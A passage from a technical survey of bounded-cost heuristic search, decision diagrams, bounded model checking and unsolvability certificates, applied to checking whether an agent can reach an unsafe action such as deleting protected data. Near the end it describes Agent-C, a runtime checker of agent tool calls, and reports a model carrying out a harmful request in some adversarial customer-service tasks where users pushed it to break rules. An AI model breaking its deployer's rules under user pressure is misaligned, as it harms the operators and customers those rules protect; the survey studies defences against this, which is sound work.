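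They measured the effect on the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a 4 × 4 frame. With the bound set to each puzzle's minimum cost, potential search expanded about 2.05 million states on average over 75 puzzles. With a bound 10% higher, it expanded about 259,000, and with a bound 50% higher, about 18,400. With the bound at the minimum, a rival method with a well-chosen setting expanded about 882,000. However, the best setting depended on how far the bound was above the minimum, which a user would not normally know.

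Potential search does not account for how much work it will take to reach the goal. In *Faster Bounded-Cost Search Using Inadmissible Estimates*, Thayer, Stern and colleagues (2012) used the estimated number of remaining actions as a proxy for this work. Among the states whose estimated total cost is within the bound, their algorithm BEES expands the one with the fewest estimated actions remaining. If there are no such states, BEES expands states in A\* order, while a variant called BEEPS uses potential search. The estimates that set the order can be too high without harm, because the program discards states using only a separate, admissible heuristic.

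In five test domains, the new algorithms performed almost the same as potential search when all actions had equal costs. When costs differed, the new algorithms were up to 10,000 times faster. The largest gains came in a version of the 15-puzzle in which moving tile number t costs 1/t. One reason is that potential search can follow a long chain of low-cost actions when a few high-cost ones would also fit the budget. *Cost Based Satisficing Search Considered Harmful* (2011) analyses how very low-cost actions can trap searches guided by cost.

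The same preference for short routes can produce an expensive sequence. If a request costs 6 and B = 9, BEES, using action counts from the lock-free model, can return the sequence enter, ask, unlock, delete after four expansions. This sequence costs 9, while the minimum is 5. It answers the bounded question correctly, but an analyst would be wrong to report 9 as the cost of the cheapest unsafe sequence.

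To find the minimum with such an algorithm, the analyst can lower the bound to just below the cost of the sequence found and search again, repeating until a search finds none. The last search always has to prove that no unsafe sequence exists within its bound. In the example, a search with B = 8 finds a sequence of cost 5, and a search with B = 4 finds none, so the minimum is 5. Stern and colleagues propose the same procedure.

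### Settling for nearly the cheapest

An analyst without a particular budget can ask for a sequence that costs at most w times the minimum, for example w = 1.25. Focal search does this by tracking f_min, the lowest f in the queue, which never exceeds the minimum cost if the heuristic is admissible. It may expand any state with f ≤ w·f_min and chooses among these by a second rule, such as the fewest actions left. The result also gives a lower bound on the cost of any unsafe sequence. If the program returns a sequence of cost 10 with w = 1.25, no unsafe sequence costs less than 8. *Dynamic Potential Search*, by Gilon, Felner and Stern, introduces an algorithm of the same name that ranks states by potential in this setting, with w·f_min in place of a fixed bound.

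Both methods can stall because f_min often rises slowly. The program can't expand a promising state just above the threshold until it has expanded every state with the lowest f, and the second rule may keep choosing other states instead. In *Probabilistic Focal Search*, Vu, Le and colleagues (2026) have the program choose at random between following the second rule and expanding a state with the lowest f. The guarantee on cost stays the same. In their main setting, the program follows the second rule 70% of the time.

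The methods ran at seven values of w between 1.05 and 2, with a limit of 300 seconds per run. The table gives the percentage of runs that found a solution.

| Problem | Focal search | With random choice | Dynamic Potential Search | With random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15-puzzle | 44.3 | 83.6 | 65.4 | 77.7 |
| Pancake sorting | 70.2 | 72.0 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Round trip of 40 cities | 78.6 | 99.4 | 89.3 | 96.0 |
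| Round trip of 50 cities | 58.3 | 96.4 | 79.1 | 88.7 |

The gain was small for pancake sorting, in which the program orders a stack by flipping its top part. In one instance that Vu and colleagues examined, the threshold was high enough from the start, so raising f_min admitted no useful states and the extra expansions were wasted. Loose bounds had a similar effect. For 50 cities at w = 2, both versions of focal search solved every instance, but the version with the random choice expanded about 26% more states.

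A more direct remedy is to find the minimum cost first and set the threshold from it. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Focal Search in Multi-Agent Path Finding with Tighter Lower Bounds*, did this for teams of robots and cut running time by 23.5% on average when the robots were moderately to densely packed. The second search was worthwhile because the goal was a path with few collisions, and the cheapest path often has many. A safety analyst who wants the minimum cost would need only the first search.

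### When there is nothing to find

A heuristic speeds up a search by setting the order in which the program expands states and by letting it discard states whose f exceeds the bound. A good order helps the program find a flagged state early. If no unsafe sequence exists within the bound, only discarding helps, because the program has to empty the queue whatever the order.

Thayer and colleagues state that, on a problem without a solution, every bounded-cost algorithm they compared expands exactly the states with f ≤ B, and the algorithms differ only in how often they expand the same state again. In the maintenance example with B = 4 and the lock-free heuristic, these are the six states with f = 4, whatever the search order. The more elaborate algorithms can be slower. On a set of travel-planning problems with low bounds, few of which had solutions, plain potential search was the fastest because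 the others spent time computing additional estimates that helped little.

How many states the program can discard depends on how close h is to the true remaining cost. A heuristic from a smaller model can be poor if that model leaves out the detail that makes the system safe. Suppose that nobody can turn the retention lock off. The agent can then never delete the data, and the model has eight reachable states. The lock-free model still gives a remaining cost of 4 at the start. With B = 8, no reachable state has f above the bound, so the program expands all eight, as it would without a heuristic.

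In experiments with a simulated cleaning robot, Thayer and colleagues found that searches were easy when the cost bound was very low, hardest when it was near what they took to be the minimum cost, and easy again when it was generous. With a bound well below the minimum, the program can discard most states, and with one well above it, there are many solutions to find. An analyst who wants to establish the exact minimum has to search in the hard region, because this requires showing that a solution exists within a bound of C\* but not within a bound just below it.

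In *Bidirectional Heuristic Search Reconsidered*, Kaindl and Kainz found the same imbalance in searches that work forwards from the start and backwards from the goal at once. They showed that the two searches meet, and that most of the effort comes afterwards, in looking for better solutions and proving that none remains. Researchers had long blamed the method's disappointing results on the two searches passing each other without meeting. Backward search also needs a way to list the states that come before a given one, and a goal state to start from, which may be unavailable when the flagged states are defined only by a test.

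Anyone can check the 93-move solution to Wang's puzzle by replaying it. To rule out every shorter solution, Wang ran a breadth-first search that discarded any state with g + h ≥ 93. The search retained 1,863,925,136 states before the queue was empty. If the heuristic had given 93 for the starting state instead of 75, the program could have discarded that state and ended the search immediately.

### Memory and repeated work

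Many searches run out of memory before they run out of time. A\* and the other algorithms above store every state they reach, and the number of states often grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. Wang's search ran on a computer with 16 GiB of memory by grouping states that have the same occupied squares and storing each group in 11 bytes. The groups took up about 6.7 GB in all, and the index, the queue and the distance tables needed additional memory. The search once stopped at a preset limit of 600 million groups, and it could prove nothing until Wang raised the limit and resumed from the saved queue. A model with 31 independent yes-or-no facts has more states than this search retained.

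Iterative deepening saves memory by storing only the current path. In its heuristic form, IDA\*, the program follows each path until f exceeds a limit, then backs up and tries the next. If a round finds no flagged state, the program sets the limit to the lowest f that exceeded it and starts over. The first flagged state it finds is the cheapest to reach. For the bounded-cost question, one round with the limit set to B is enough.

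In the maintenance example with a request cost of 6 and the lock-free heuristic, the first round has a limit of 4 and finds nothing. The second round has a limit of 5. If the program tries actions in the order of the original table, it takes five expansions to find the sequence that costs 5.

The first round takes nine expansions to visit only six different states because the program keeps no record of the states it has visited. It follows "enter, load" and "load, enter" separately, although both lead to the same state. This repetition gets much worse in larger models. Ten independent actions that the agent can take in any order produce only 1,024 states but 3,628,800 complete orderings. Kaindl and Kainz describe how a program can avoid part of this repetition by using whatever memory is available for a table of states it has already visited.

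IDA\* also repeats earlier rounds. This matters little if each round is several times larger than the one before, since most of the work is then in the last round. But if costs vary widely, each round may add only one new path, and examining n paths can then take on the order of n² expansions. Raising the limit faster avoids this, but it can overshoot the minimum cost and make the search far larger.

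Iterative Budgeted Exponential Search, by Helmert and colleagues, controls both risks. For a given budget of expansions, the program doubles the cost limit, then repeatedly halves the remaining interval, until it finds the lowest limit that the budget is too small to search completely. It has then searched every lower limit completely, so the minimum cost is at least this high. It doubles the budget and repeats. Let n be the number of paths with f at most C\*. The last budget is less than 2n, the budgets sum to less than 4n, and the number of rounds per budget grows with the logarithm of C\*. For whole-number costs, the total is therefore at most proportional to n log C\*.

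In tests on 100 standard 15-puzzles at unit cost, the new tree search and IDA\* expanded the same number of nodes, about 242 million on average. When each tile had a slightly different cost, IDA\* solved only 57 puzzles within four hours, averaging 62 billion expansions on those. The new tree search in its best setting solved all 100, averaging 673 million. On a problem designed so that the number of nodes grows sharply just above the minimum cost, two methods that raise the cost limit quickly solved 3 of 100 instances, while IDA\* and the new tree search solved them all.

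The framework's second version stores states, which also limits the repeated expansions that inconsistent heuristics cause. On a graph of 20,002 states built to provoke such expansions, A\* needed about 75 million expansions, and this version needed about 84,000 in one of its settings.

The table compares the algorithms when a solution exists and the heuristic is admissible. As before, n is the number of paths with f at most C\*.

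| Algorithm | First sequence returned | Expansions in the worst case | Stored states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | fewest actions | each state once | all states met |
| Dijkstra's algorithm | cheapest | each state with g ≤ C\* once | all states met |
| A\* with a consistent heuristic | cheapest | each state with f ≤ C\* once | all states met |
| Potential search | any within B | states with f ≤ B, some repeatedly | all states met |
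| IDA\* | cheapest | on the order of n² | current path |
| Budgeted tree search | cheapest | on the order of n log C\* | current path |

Helmert and colleagues note that when no solution exists, their version with stored states searches the whole graph and reports that there is none, whereas the version that saves memory by storing only the current path may go round a loop forever. A cost bound B prevents endless looping if every action costs at least some fixed positive amount, because only finitely many paths then fit within B. If a loop costs nothing, the program needs to recognise states it has already visited.

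## Searching whole sets of states with logic

An explicit search stores states one by one, so it runs out of memory when a model has too many. Symbolic search instead stores a condition that many states satisfy. In the maintenance model, the condition "the data are not deleted, and the agent is inside if the lock is off" describes all 12 unflagged states.

Symbolic programs use either decision-diagram search or bounded model checking. Decision-diagram search computes the set of states reachable at each cost and stores each set as a compact graph. Bounded model checking builds a single logical formula that is satisfiable exactly when an unsafe sequence of at most k actions exists, and a solver checks whether the formula is satisfiable.

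### Storing a set as a decision diagram

A state of the maintenance model assigns true or false to five facts: inside, unlocked, permitted, loaded and deleted. A set of states is therefore a function that gives 1 for the assignments in the set and 0 for all others. A binary decision diagram (BDD) represents this function as a graph. Each node tests one fact and has one edge for true and one for false, and every path ends at 1 or 0. All paths test the facts in the same order. The program merges identical parts of the graph and removes tests that don't affect the result.

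A larger set of states can have a smaller diagram. With the facts in the order above, the start state needs five nodes, one per fact. The set of all 12 unflagged states needs only three, because its diagram doesn't have to test whether the agent has permission or has loaded the role file.

A decision diagram can save a lot of memory. Suppose a model has 31 independent facts, each of which the agent can make true with one action. After 15 actions, exactly 15 facts are true, and there are 300,540,195 such states. An explicit search would have to store every one, while the decision diagram needs only 271 nodes, because each point on a path depends only on how many of the facts tested so far are true.

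### Expanding one cost at a time

For each action a, the program stores a transition relation T_a(x, x′), a condition that holds if action a leads from state x to state x′. For unlock, the condition requires that in x the agent is inside and the lock is on, that in x′ the lock is off, and that the other four facts stay the same. The successors of a set S under action a are all states x′ for which some state x satisfies both S(x) and T_a(x, x′). The program computes the successors of the whole set at once with a few operations on diagrams.

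Let R_g be the set of states whose cheapest route from the start costs exactly g. If all costs are positive whole numbers, the program can compute these sets in order:

R₀ = {s₀}

R_g = the union, over all actions a, of the successors under a of R_{g−c(a)}, without the states already in R₀, …, R_{g−1}

The table shows two of these sets for the version of the example where a request costs 6. As before, "unlocked" implies the agent is inside.

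| Cost | States in the set |
|---|---|
| 2 | unlocked; inside and loaded; outside, permitted and loaded |
| 3 | unlocked and loaded; inside, permitted and loaded |

Every action except ask costs 1, so the program gets the set at cost 3 by applying those actions to the set at cost 2. It reaches "unlocked and loaded" by loading the role file in the first state or unlocking in the second. It reaches "inside, permitted and loaded" by applying the role file in the second state or entering from the third. The program first uses ask at cost 6, when it applies that action to the start state.

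The set at cost 5 is the first to contain a flagged state, so the minimum cost is 5. To recover the sequence, the program works backwards from the flagged state. It finds an action a and a state in R_{5−c(a)} from which a leads to the flagged state, then repeats the search from that state, with its cost in place of 5, until it reaches the start. If none of the sets R₀, …, R_B contains a flagged state, no unsafe sequence has a cost of B or less. When some actions have cost 0, R_g depends on itself, and the program must apply the zero-cost actions repeatedly until the set stops growing.

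Searching backwards is also easier with sets, because the program can start from the condition "deleted", which is represented by a diagram with a single node. *SymK* (Speck, 2023) describes a planner that searches in both directions without a heuristic. Before each step, the planner chooses a direction by comparing how long the last forward and backward steps took.

### Why the order of the facts matters

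Suppose the agent maintains n servers, each with its own lock and its own write permission. In some states, it can delete data from at least one server. With uᵢ for "server i is unlocked" and pᵢ for "the agent has permission on server i", these are the states that satisfy

(u₁ ∧ p₁) ∨ (u₂ ∧ p₂) ∨ … ∨ (uₙ ∧ pₙ).

If the diagram tests each server's lock and permission together, it needs 2n nodes. If it tests all the locks and then all the permissions, it needs 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 nodes, because each combination of open locks requires a different test of the permissions. For 20 servers, the first order needs 40 nodes and the second needs 2,097,150.

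A good order keeps related facts close together. SymK chooses its order by analysing which facts influence which others. However, some sets, such as those describing the multiplication of two numbers, need exponentially many nodes in any order. Speck, Geißer and Mattmüller (2020) also point out in *When Perfect Is Not Good Enough* that it is almost impossible to predict a diagram's size without building it.

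### Heuristics can make the diagrams larger

*OBDDs in heuristic search* (Edelkamp and Reffel, 1998) introduced BDDA\*, the first symbolic version of A\*. It uses a precomputed decision diagram of the states with each heuristic value h. BDDA\* intersects the set of states reached at cost g with each of these diagrams, then expands the states with the lowest f = g + h. The heuristic can again come from a smaller model. *Symbolic A\* Search with Pattern Databases and the Merge-and-Shrink Abstraction* (Edelkamp, Kissmann and Torralba) converts two leading heuristics of this kind into decision diagrams.

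The lock-free heuristic splits the set at cost 2 in the table into two parts. The unlocked state has f = 5 and the other two states have f = 4, so a search with B = 4 can discard the unlocked state. But the two parts need 5 and 7 nodes, while the undivided set needs only 9.

In explicit search, a consistent heuristic never increases the number of states that A\* must expand, apart from ties. Speck and colleagues proved that BDDA\* has no such guarantee. Even the perfect heuristic, which gives the exact remaining cost, can make the diagrams exponentially larger. In their construction, the agent sets 2n switches one after another, each to on or off, and can reach the goal only if switches i and n + i are both on for some i. Without a heuristic, the set after 2n steps contains every combination of switches, so its diagram doesn't test any of them. The perfect heuristic removes the combinations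 that cannot lead to the goal. The remaining set has the same form as the condition for the n servers, and testing the switches in numerical order makes its diagram exponentially large. They also proved that in other models the perfect heuristic can make the diagrams exponentially smaller.

They then tested 35 domains from planning competitions, measuring the total size of the diagrams that a forward search expands. With a perfect heuristic, the total was on average 13% of the size without a heuristic. No real program has a perfect heuristic, so they also tried one that gives half the true remaining cost everywhere. With that one, the total was on average 14% larger than without a heuristic. The effect ranged from a reduction to 0.5% of the original size in one domain to a more than fivefold increase in another. These figures exclude the time needed to compute the heuristic, and including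 it would make the heuristic look worse.

Other ways of adding heuristics have done better in some tests. *State-set branching* (Jensen, Veloso and Bryant, 2008) reports that its method beat ordinary A\* in almost all domains tested, often by several orders of magnitude, and substantially outperformed BDDA\*. Speck and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the wider literature that every version of BDDA\* does better than search without a heuristic in some domains and worse in others.

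### A formula for k actions

Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (1999), proposed bounded model checking to avoid the growth of decision diagrams. The program makes k + 1 copies of the facts, x₀, x₁, …, xₖ, where xₜ describes the state after t actions. For reaching a flagged state, the formula is

I(x₀) ∧ T(x₀, x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ (F(x₀) ∨ F(x₁) ∨ … ∨ F(xₖ)).

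The formula I is true of the start state, T is true of two states if some action leads from the first to the second, and F is true of flagged states. A SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a formula, either finds a solution or proves that there is none. A solution describes an unsafe sequence of at most k actions, and if there is no solution, no such sequence exists. If the analyst raises k one step at a time, the first solution found gives an unsafe sequence with the fewest actions.

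The formula requires k transitions even if the agent reaches a flagged state earlier, so every state must have a successor. The maintenance model does not meet this condition, because a run ends when the agent deletes the data and no run has more than five actions. For k = 6, the formula would have no solution, although the agent can delete the data in four actions. Adding a "wait" action that leaves the state unchanged and has zero cost fixes this.

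### Adding costs and choosing the number of steps

To include costs, the program adds a true-or-false variable for each action at each step and requires exactly one action per step. The cost constraint is then

Σₜ Σₐ c(a) · aₜ ≤ B,

where aₜ is 1 if the agent takes action a at step t and 0 otherwise. An SMT solver, which extends SAT solving with arithmetic and other theories, can take this constraint as it stands. For a plain SAT solver, the program must first translate the addition into logic.

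Let c_min be the smallest cost of any action other than wait. If c_min is positive, the cost bound B also limits the number of steps. A sequence of n actions costs at least n · c_min, so k = ⌊B/c_min⌋ steps are enough, where the brackets mean rounding down. A single action with a very low cost can make this limit much larger. For B = 5, adding an action that costs 0.1 to a model where c_min is 1 raises the limit from 5 steps to 50.

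The argument fails if some actions cost 0. Suppose loading and applying the role file both cost 0. The sequence enter, unlock, load, apply, delete then costs 3 but has five actions. A formula with B = 3 and three steps has no solution, so an analyst who took this as proof that no unsafe sequence costs 3 or less would miss this one.

The analyst then needs a length limit that doesn't depend on costs. A cheapest unsafe sequence never has to repeat a state, so the number of states minus one is always enough. This limit is 13 in the example but far too large for most models. Biere and colleagues suggest a smaller one, the length of the longest run that never repeats a state, which is 5 in the example. A SAT solver can check whether a given number is this length. They also define the model's diameter, the number of steps that is enough to reach every reachable state. The diameter is often smaller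 still, but it isn't enough for a search with a cost bound, because the shortest route to an unsafe state may exceed the bound when a longer one doesn't. Other methods, such as k-induction and IC3, can prove that no unsafe sequence of any length exists.

An analyst can find the minimum cost with MaxSAT, in which the solver must satisfy some conditions and minimizes the total penalty for violating the others. The solver must satisfy the formula for k steps. For each action a and step t, there is an optional condition that the agent does not take a at t, with a penalty of c(a) for violating it. The total penalty is the cost of the sequence.

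The result is the cheapest sequence with at most k actions, which may not be the cheapest overall. In the example with a request cost of 6, MaxSAT returns a cost of 9 for k = 4, because the cheaper sequence has five actions. A returned cost C is the true minimum if k is at least ⌊C/c_min⌋, since any cheaper sequence would fit within k steps. For C = 9 this bound is nine steps, and with k = 9 the solver finds the sequence of cost 5.

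### The example with a budget of 5

With B = 5 and a request cost of 6, the cheapest action costs 1, so k = 5 is enough. The formula has 30 variables for the facts, five at each of six points in time, and 35 for the actions, seven at each of five steps. All five facts are false at time 0. For each step t from 0 to 4, the conditions are:

```
exactly one of enter, unlock, ask, load, apply, delete, wait

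enter[t]   implies  not inside[t]
unlock[t]  implies  inside[t] and not unlocked[t]
ask[t]     implies  not permitted[t]
load[t]    implies  not loaded[t]
apply[t]   implies  loaded[t] and not permitted[t]
delete[t]  implies  inside[t] and unlocked[t] and permitted[t]
deleted[t] implies  wait[t]

inside[t+1]    =  inside[t] or enter[t]
unlocked[t+1]  =  unlocked[t] or unlock[t]
permitted[t+1] =  permitted[t] or ask[t] or apply[t]
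loaded[t+1]    =  loaded[t] or load[t]
deleted[t+1]   =  deleted[t] or delete[t]
```

The last five lines also require a false fact to stay false unless an action makes it true. Without this constraint, the solver could set "permitted" to true between two steps.

Two conditions apply to the whole sequence. The sum of enter[t] + unlock[t] + 6·ask[t] + load[t] + apply[t] + delete[t] over the five steps must be at most 5, and deleted[5] must be true. Testing only the last state is enough because the data stay deleted while the agent waits.

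The solver might return a solution in which load[0], enter[1], apply[2], unlock[3] and delete[4] are true. Reading the true action variable at each step gives the sequence load, enter, apply, unlock, delete, which costs 5. There are six solutions, one for each unsafe sequence that uses only the role file.

With B = 4, there is no solution, and a solver can prove this without going through the possible sequences one by one.

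### Which models suit which method

Biere and colleagues compared SAT-based checking with a BDD-based model checker with improved handling of large transition relations. The table gives some of their results with PROVE, which was faster than their other solver on the harder multiplier and shift-circuit tasks.

| Task | Decision diagrams | SAT solver |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier, seventh output bit | 258 seconds | 2 seconds |
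| Multiplier, ninth output bit | over 1 GB of memory | 29 seconds |
| Shift circuit with 6 registers | 509 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Shift circuit with 7 registers | over 1 GB of memory | 2 seconds |
| Finding a fault in a circuit with 15 cells | 1,429 seconds | 1 second |

The comparison favours the solver because the researchers deliberately chose circuits known to be hard for decision diagrams. Also, only the circuit in the last row had a fault to find. For the correct version of this circuit, the researchers knew of no limit on how long a counterexample could be, so they could only rule out counterexamples of 5 and 10 steps.

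Each step adds another copy of the transition relation to the formula, so bounded model checking suits models with many facts in which the unsafe sequences of interest are short. Decision diagrams can cover long sequences with little extra computation if the sets of states keep a regular structure. They had already done so for some systems with more than 10²⁰ states before 1999.

Checking each function separately can limit the size of the formula for a large program. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to propose a contract for each function, stating what it requires and what it guarantees. A bounded model checker tests the function against its contract, which can then replace the function's code when checking the functions that call it. In one example, a function reads four bytes from a given address, and the proposed contract requires only that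 the address is not empty. The checker finds a counterexample with fewer than four readable bytes, so the language model tightens the contract, and the function passes. The system has found confirmed defects in heavily tested software, but its proofs hold only up to the chosen bounds and under the stated contracts. If the checker reports success but had no conditions to check, the system counts the result as inconclusive.

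Explicit search does well when a good heuristic leaves few states to expand. *SetA\**, which presents another symbolic version of A\*, likewise reports that handling sets of states is essential when the heuristic is weak, but that the algorithm expands single states when it is strong.

Both kinds of program compete to find cheapest plans in a track of the International Planning Competition. Speck reports that a symbolic planner won this track in 2014 and that a planner based on symbolic heuristics came second in 2018. In 2023, planners that relied mainly on symbolic methods finished in the middle. Speck attributes this partly to unusually large problems, such as a Rubik's Cube domain in which actions have very many conditional effects. Ragnarok, a portfolio that runs several planners, including SymK, won in 2023. An explicit planner that is also part of Ragnarok came second. An analyst who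 doesn't know in advance how a model will behave can likewise run several methods.

### Checking an agent's next call

An SMT solver can also check each tool call a language model proposes before the agent carries it out. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a program that does this. Developers write rules about the order of calls, their arguments and the state of the tools, such as "authenticate the customer before reading an order". Agent-C translates the rules and the record of past calls into logic. It then adds the proposed call and uses the SMT solver Z3 to check whether any continuation of the record can still satisfy the rules.

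Suppose the agent must ask an administrator before it deletes production data. It has entered, unlocked, loaded and applied the role file, and now proposes delete without having asked. No later action can satisfy the rule, so the formula has no solution and Agent-C rejects the call. If the language model runs on the developer's own machines, Agent-C can back up to just before the rejected call and generate another. The access this requires isn't available for commercial models, so Agent-C prompts them again instead.

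Bounded model checking searches for a future that breaks the rules, so a solution is a warning. Agent-C searches for a future that keeps the rules, and it accepts a call only if Z3 finds one. Agent-C therefore rejects the call if Z3 times out, whereas a timeout in bounded model checking leaves open whether a violation is possible.

Agent-C needs no finite model of what each call does because it works from the record of actual calls. It also doesn't check whether the tools could carry out the continuation. For example, if a rule says the agent must close every file it opens, Agent-C lets the agent open a file because a call to close it could follow, even if the closing tool is broken. If the agent stops while the file is still open, the run ends in an error state. The guarantee of full compliance covers only runs that end without such an error, and it assumes that no other process changes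 the tools' state.

Checking only the next call also cannot reveal a gap in the rules. If the rule required only write permission before deletion, every step of the route through the role file would pass the check. A search of the finite model would find this route and its cost before the agent ran.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, with 165 ordinary tasks and 34 adversarial ones, in which the user tried to get the agent to break the rules. Agents with Agent-C followed the rules in every task, as the design should ensure if the rules are encoded correctly. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 5 of the 17 adversarial shop tasks.

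Less predictably, the checks also helped agents complete ordinary tasks within the rules. In the shop, the share of tasks completed this way rose from 76.5% to 80.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 25.5% to 53.3% for the smaller model Qwen3-32B. With the checks, Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds per ordinary task instead of 333.

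## Proving that no unsafe sequence exists within the bound

Suppose a bounded model checker, which builds one formula for all runs of up to k actions, finds no unsafe sequence for k = 20. The model may still have one with 21 actions. To rule out longer unsafe sequences, the analyst needs either a proof that longer sequences cannot reach any new states or a safety argument that doesn't depend on sequence length.

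### How far a bounded search has to go

A completeness threshold is a length such that, if no sequence up to that length is unsafe, no longer sequence is unsafe either. If costs don't matter, one such threshold is the diameter, the number of actions that is enough to reach any reachable state. The diameter of the maintenance model is 5, because breadth-first search finds its last new state after five actions.

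Some systems have very small thresholds. *Survey on Parameterized Verification with Threshold Automata and the Byzantine Model Checker* (2020) reports values from 1 to 8 for published synchronous distributed algorithms that tolerate faulty computers. In the worst case, however, the threshold grows exponentially with the number of facts. For example, a counter with n binary digits needs 2ⁿ − 1 steps to get from all zeros to all ones.

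When actions have costs, the diameter is not a sufficient bound on sequence length. Abdulaziz (2021), in *Cost Optimal Planning as Satisfiability*, therefore requires a length threshold such that, for every unsafe sequence, some unsafe sequence within the threshold costs no more.

Bounded model checking can limit the number of steps to B divided by the smallest action cost, but only if every action has a positive cost. The length of the longest run that never repeats a state always works as a limit, but computing it is NP-hard even when the whole graph is in memory. *Computing Plan-Length Bounds Using Lengths of Longest Paths* (2020) notes that computing this length can take exponentially longer than solving the original problem.

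Abdulaziz shows that a smaller number, the sublist diameter, also works. It is the smallest number such that any sequence of actions can be cut to at most that many actions, by deletion alone, and still lead to the same state. Deleting actions cannot raise the total cost, because no cost is negative. For example, a model might have two switches and four actions, each of which sets both switches to a different combination. A run can pass through all four combinations, so the longest run without a repeated state has three actions. The sublist diameter is 1, because the last action alone leads to the same state as the whole sequence.

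In experiments, Abdulaziz proved minimum costs for fewer planning problems than a standard planner with a strong heuristic did, but he solved some that the planner could not. The domains he lists for these successes had no zero-cost actions, so they are evidence for the simpler limit, not for the sublist diameter.

### Sets that the agent cannot leave

An analyst can avoid thresholds by finding a set of states that contains the start state, contains no flagged state, and has no transition leading out of it. The agent can never leave this set, so no action sequence of any length or cost reaches a flagged state. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, call such a set an inductive certificate. They show that one exists exactly when no flagged state is reachable. In that case the set of all reachable states meets the conditions, though a larger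 set is often easier to describe.

In the version of the maintenance model where nobody can turn the retention lock off, the condition "the lock is on and the data are not deleted" describes a suitable set. It is true at the start, no action turns the lock off, and the agent cannot delete the data while the lock is on. The condition "the data are not deleted" also holds in every reachable state, but it is too weak for the proof. It allows a state where the agent is inside with permission and the lock is off, from which the agent can delete the data. The agent never reaches that state, but checking single transitions cannot show this.

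One remedy is k-induction, which looks at several transitions at once. A SAT solver checks two claims:

- the first k states of every run from the start are unflagged;
- no chain of k unflagged states, beginning anywhere, can continue to a flagged state.

If both conditions hold, no flagged state is reachable. The first flagged state in a run would have to be either among the first k states or directly after k unflagged ones, and the conditions rule out both cases.

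With the permanent lock, the second claim fails for k = 4 because a chain can begin outside the directory with the lock off, continue with enter, load and ask, and end with delete. The claim holds for k = 5 because no longer chain of this kind exists. If the model also has a wait action, the agent could wait any number of times with the lock off, and the claim would fail for every k. The program therefore also requires all k states to differ. With that requirement, k-induction eventually succeeds on every finite model whose flagged states are unreachable, though k may have to be very large.

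IC3, also called property-directed reachability, searches for the missing condition instead. It maintains a series of sets F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on. F₀ contains only the start state, and Fᵢ contains every state the agent can reach in at most i actions, and possibly others. Whenever a state s in the latest set has a transition to a flagged state, the program checks whether the agent could have reached s in one action from a state in the previous set.

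When a state in the latest set leads to a flagged state, the program checks whether any state in the previous set leads to it. If one does, the program repeats the check for that earlier state, and a chain that leads back to the start is an unsafe sequence. If none does, the program removes the state, along with as many similar states as the same reasoning covers. Once no state in the latest set leads to a flagged one, the program adds another set. When two neighbouring sets are equal, no transition leads out of them, and the proof is complete.

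In the example, IC3 might begin with the state in which the agent is inside with permission and the lock is off. The lock is on at the start and no action turns it off, so IC3 can rule out every state with the lock off. This adds the condition "the lock is on", which was missing from "the data are not deleted". Each check involves a single transition, so the formulas, unlike those in bounded model checking, don't grow with the length of the run.

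### A certificate for a cost bound

In the original maintenance model, the agent can delete the data, so no set of this kind exists. A proof that deletion costs more than B has to include the cost. It can take the form of a function L that assigns a number to each state and satisfies two conditions:

- L(s) ≤ 0 for every flagged state s;
- L(s) ≤ c(a) + L(s′) for every transition (s, a, s′).

Every unsafe sequence then costs at least L(s₀). To prove this, take any unsafe sequence a₁, …, aₙ that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. The second condition gives one inequality for each action:

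L(s₀) ≤ c(a₁) + L(s₁)

L(s₁) ≤ c(a₂) + L(s₂)

…

L(sₙ₋₁) ≤ c(aₙ) + L(sₙ)

Adding the inequalities L(sᵢ₋₁) ≤ c(aᵢ) + L(sᵢ) for i = 1, …, n cancels L(s₁) to L(sₙ₋₁) and leaves L(s₀) ≤ c(a₁) + … + c(aₙ) + L(sₙ). Since sₙ is flagged, L(sₙ) is at most 0, so L(s₀) is at most the cost of the sequence. The proof also works if an action's cost depends on the state, with c(s, a) in place of c(a).

For the example with a request cost of 6, let L(s) be the sum of these points:

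- 1 if the agent is outside the directory;
- 1 if the lock is on;
- 2 if the agent has neither permission nor the role file, or 1 if it has the role file but no permission;
- 1 if the data are not deleted.

In both flagged states, L is 0. The table shows that no action lowers L by more than it costs.

| Action | Cost | Greatest reduction in L |
|---|---|---|
| enter | 1 | 1 |
| unlock | 1 | 1 |
| ask | 6 | 2 |
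| load | 1 | 1 |
| apply | 1 | 1 |
| delete | 1 | 1 |

At the start, L is 1 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 5. Every unsafe sequence therefore costs at least 5, so none exists within the bound B = 4. A reader can check this from the six rows without listing any states.

The same function is not a valid certificate when every action costs 1, because ask can lower L by 2. It should fail here, since the cheapest unsafe sequence then costs 4. If missing permission counts as 1 point, with or without the role file, L is valid again and equals 4 at the start.

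A consistent heuristic satisfies both conditions, so it is a complete proof if its estimate at the start exceeds B. Otherwise, a finished search can supply the function. If all costs are whole numbers and Dijkstra's algorithm has found no unsafe sequence within B, the function is L(s) = B + 1 − g(s) for each state reached within the bound, where g(s) is the cost of the cheapest route found to s, and L(s) = 0 for all other states. A checker only has to examine transitions out of states where L is positive, because the condition holds automatically elsewhere. There are nine such states in the example with B = 4.

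### Machine-checked certificates in planning

When a planner reported that no plan exists, users once had to trust the program. The first planning competition for unsolvable problems discouraged guessing by disqualifying a planner from a whole domain if it wrongly reported a problem as unsolvable. Eriksson and colleagues then built a planner that writes an inductive certificate and a separate program that checks it. If the certificate describes its set of states as a binary decision diagram, or as a logical formula of certain simple kinds, checking takes time polynomial in the size of the certificate and the model. They report that producing certificates added a tolerable overhead and checking them took a lot of computation but was feasible.

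Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, extended the idea to costs. Their certificate describes a set of pairs (s, x), where x is the cost spent on the way to state s. The set must satisfy three conditions:

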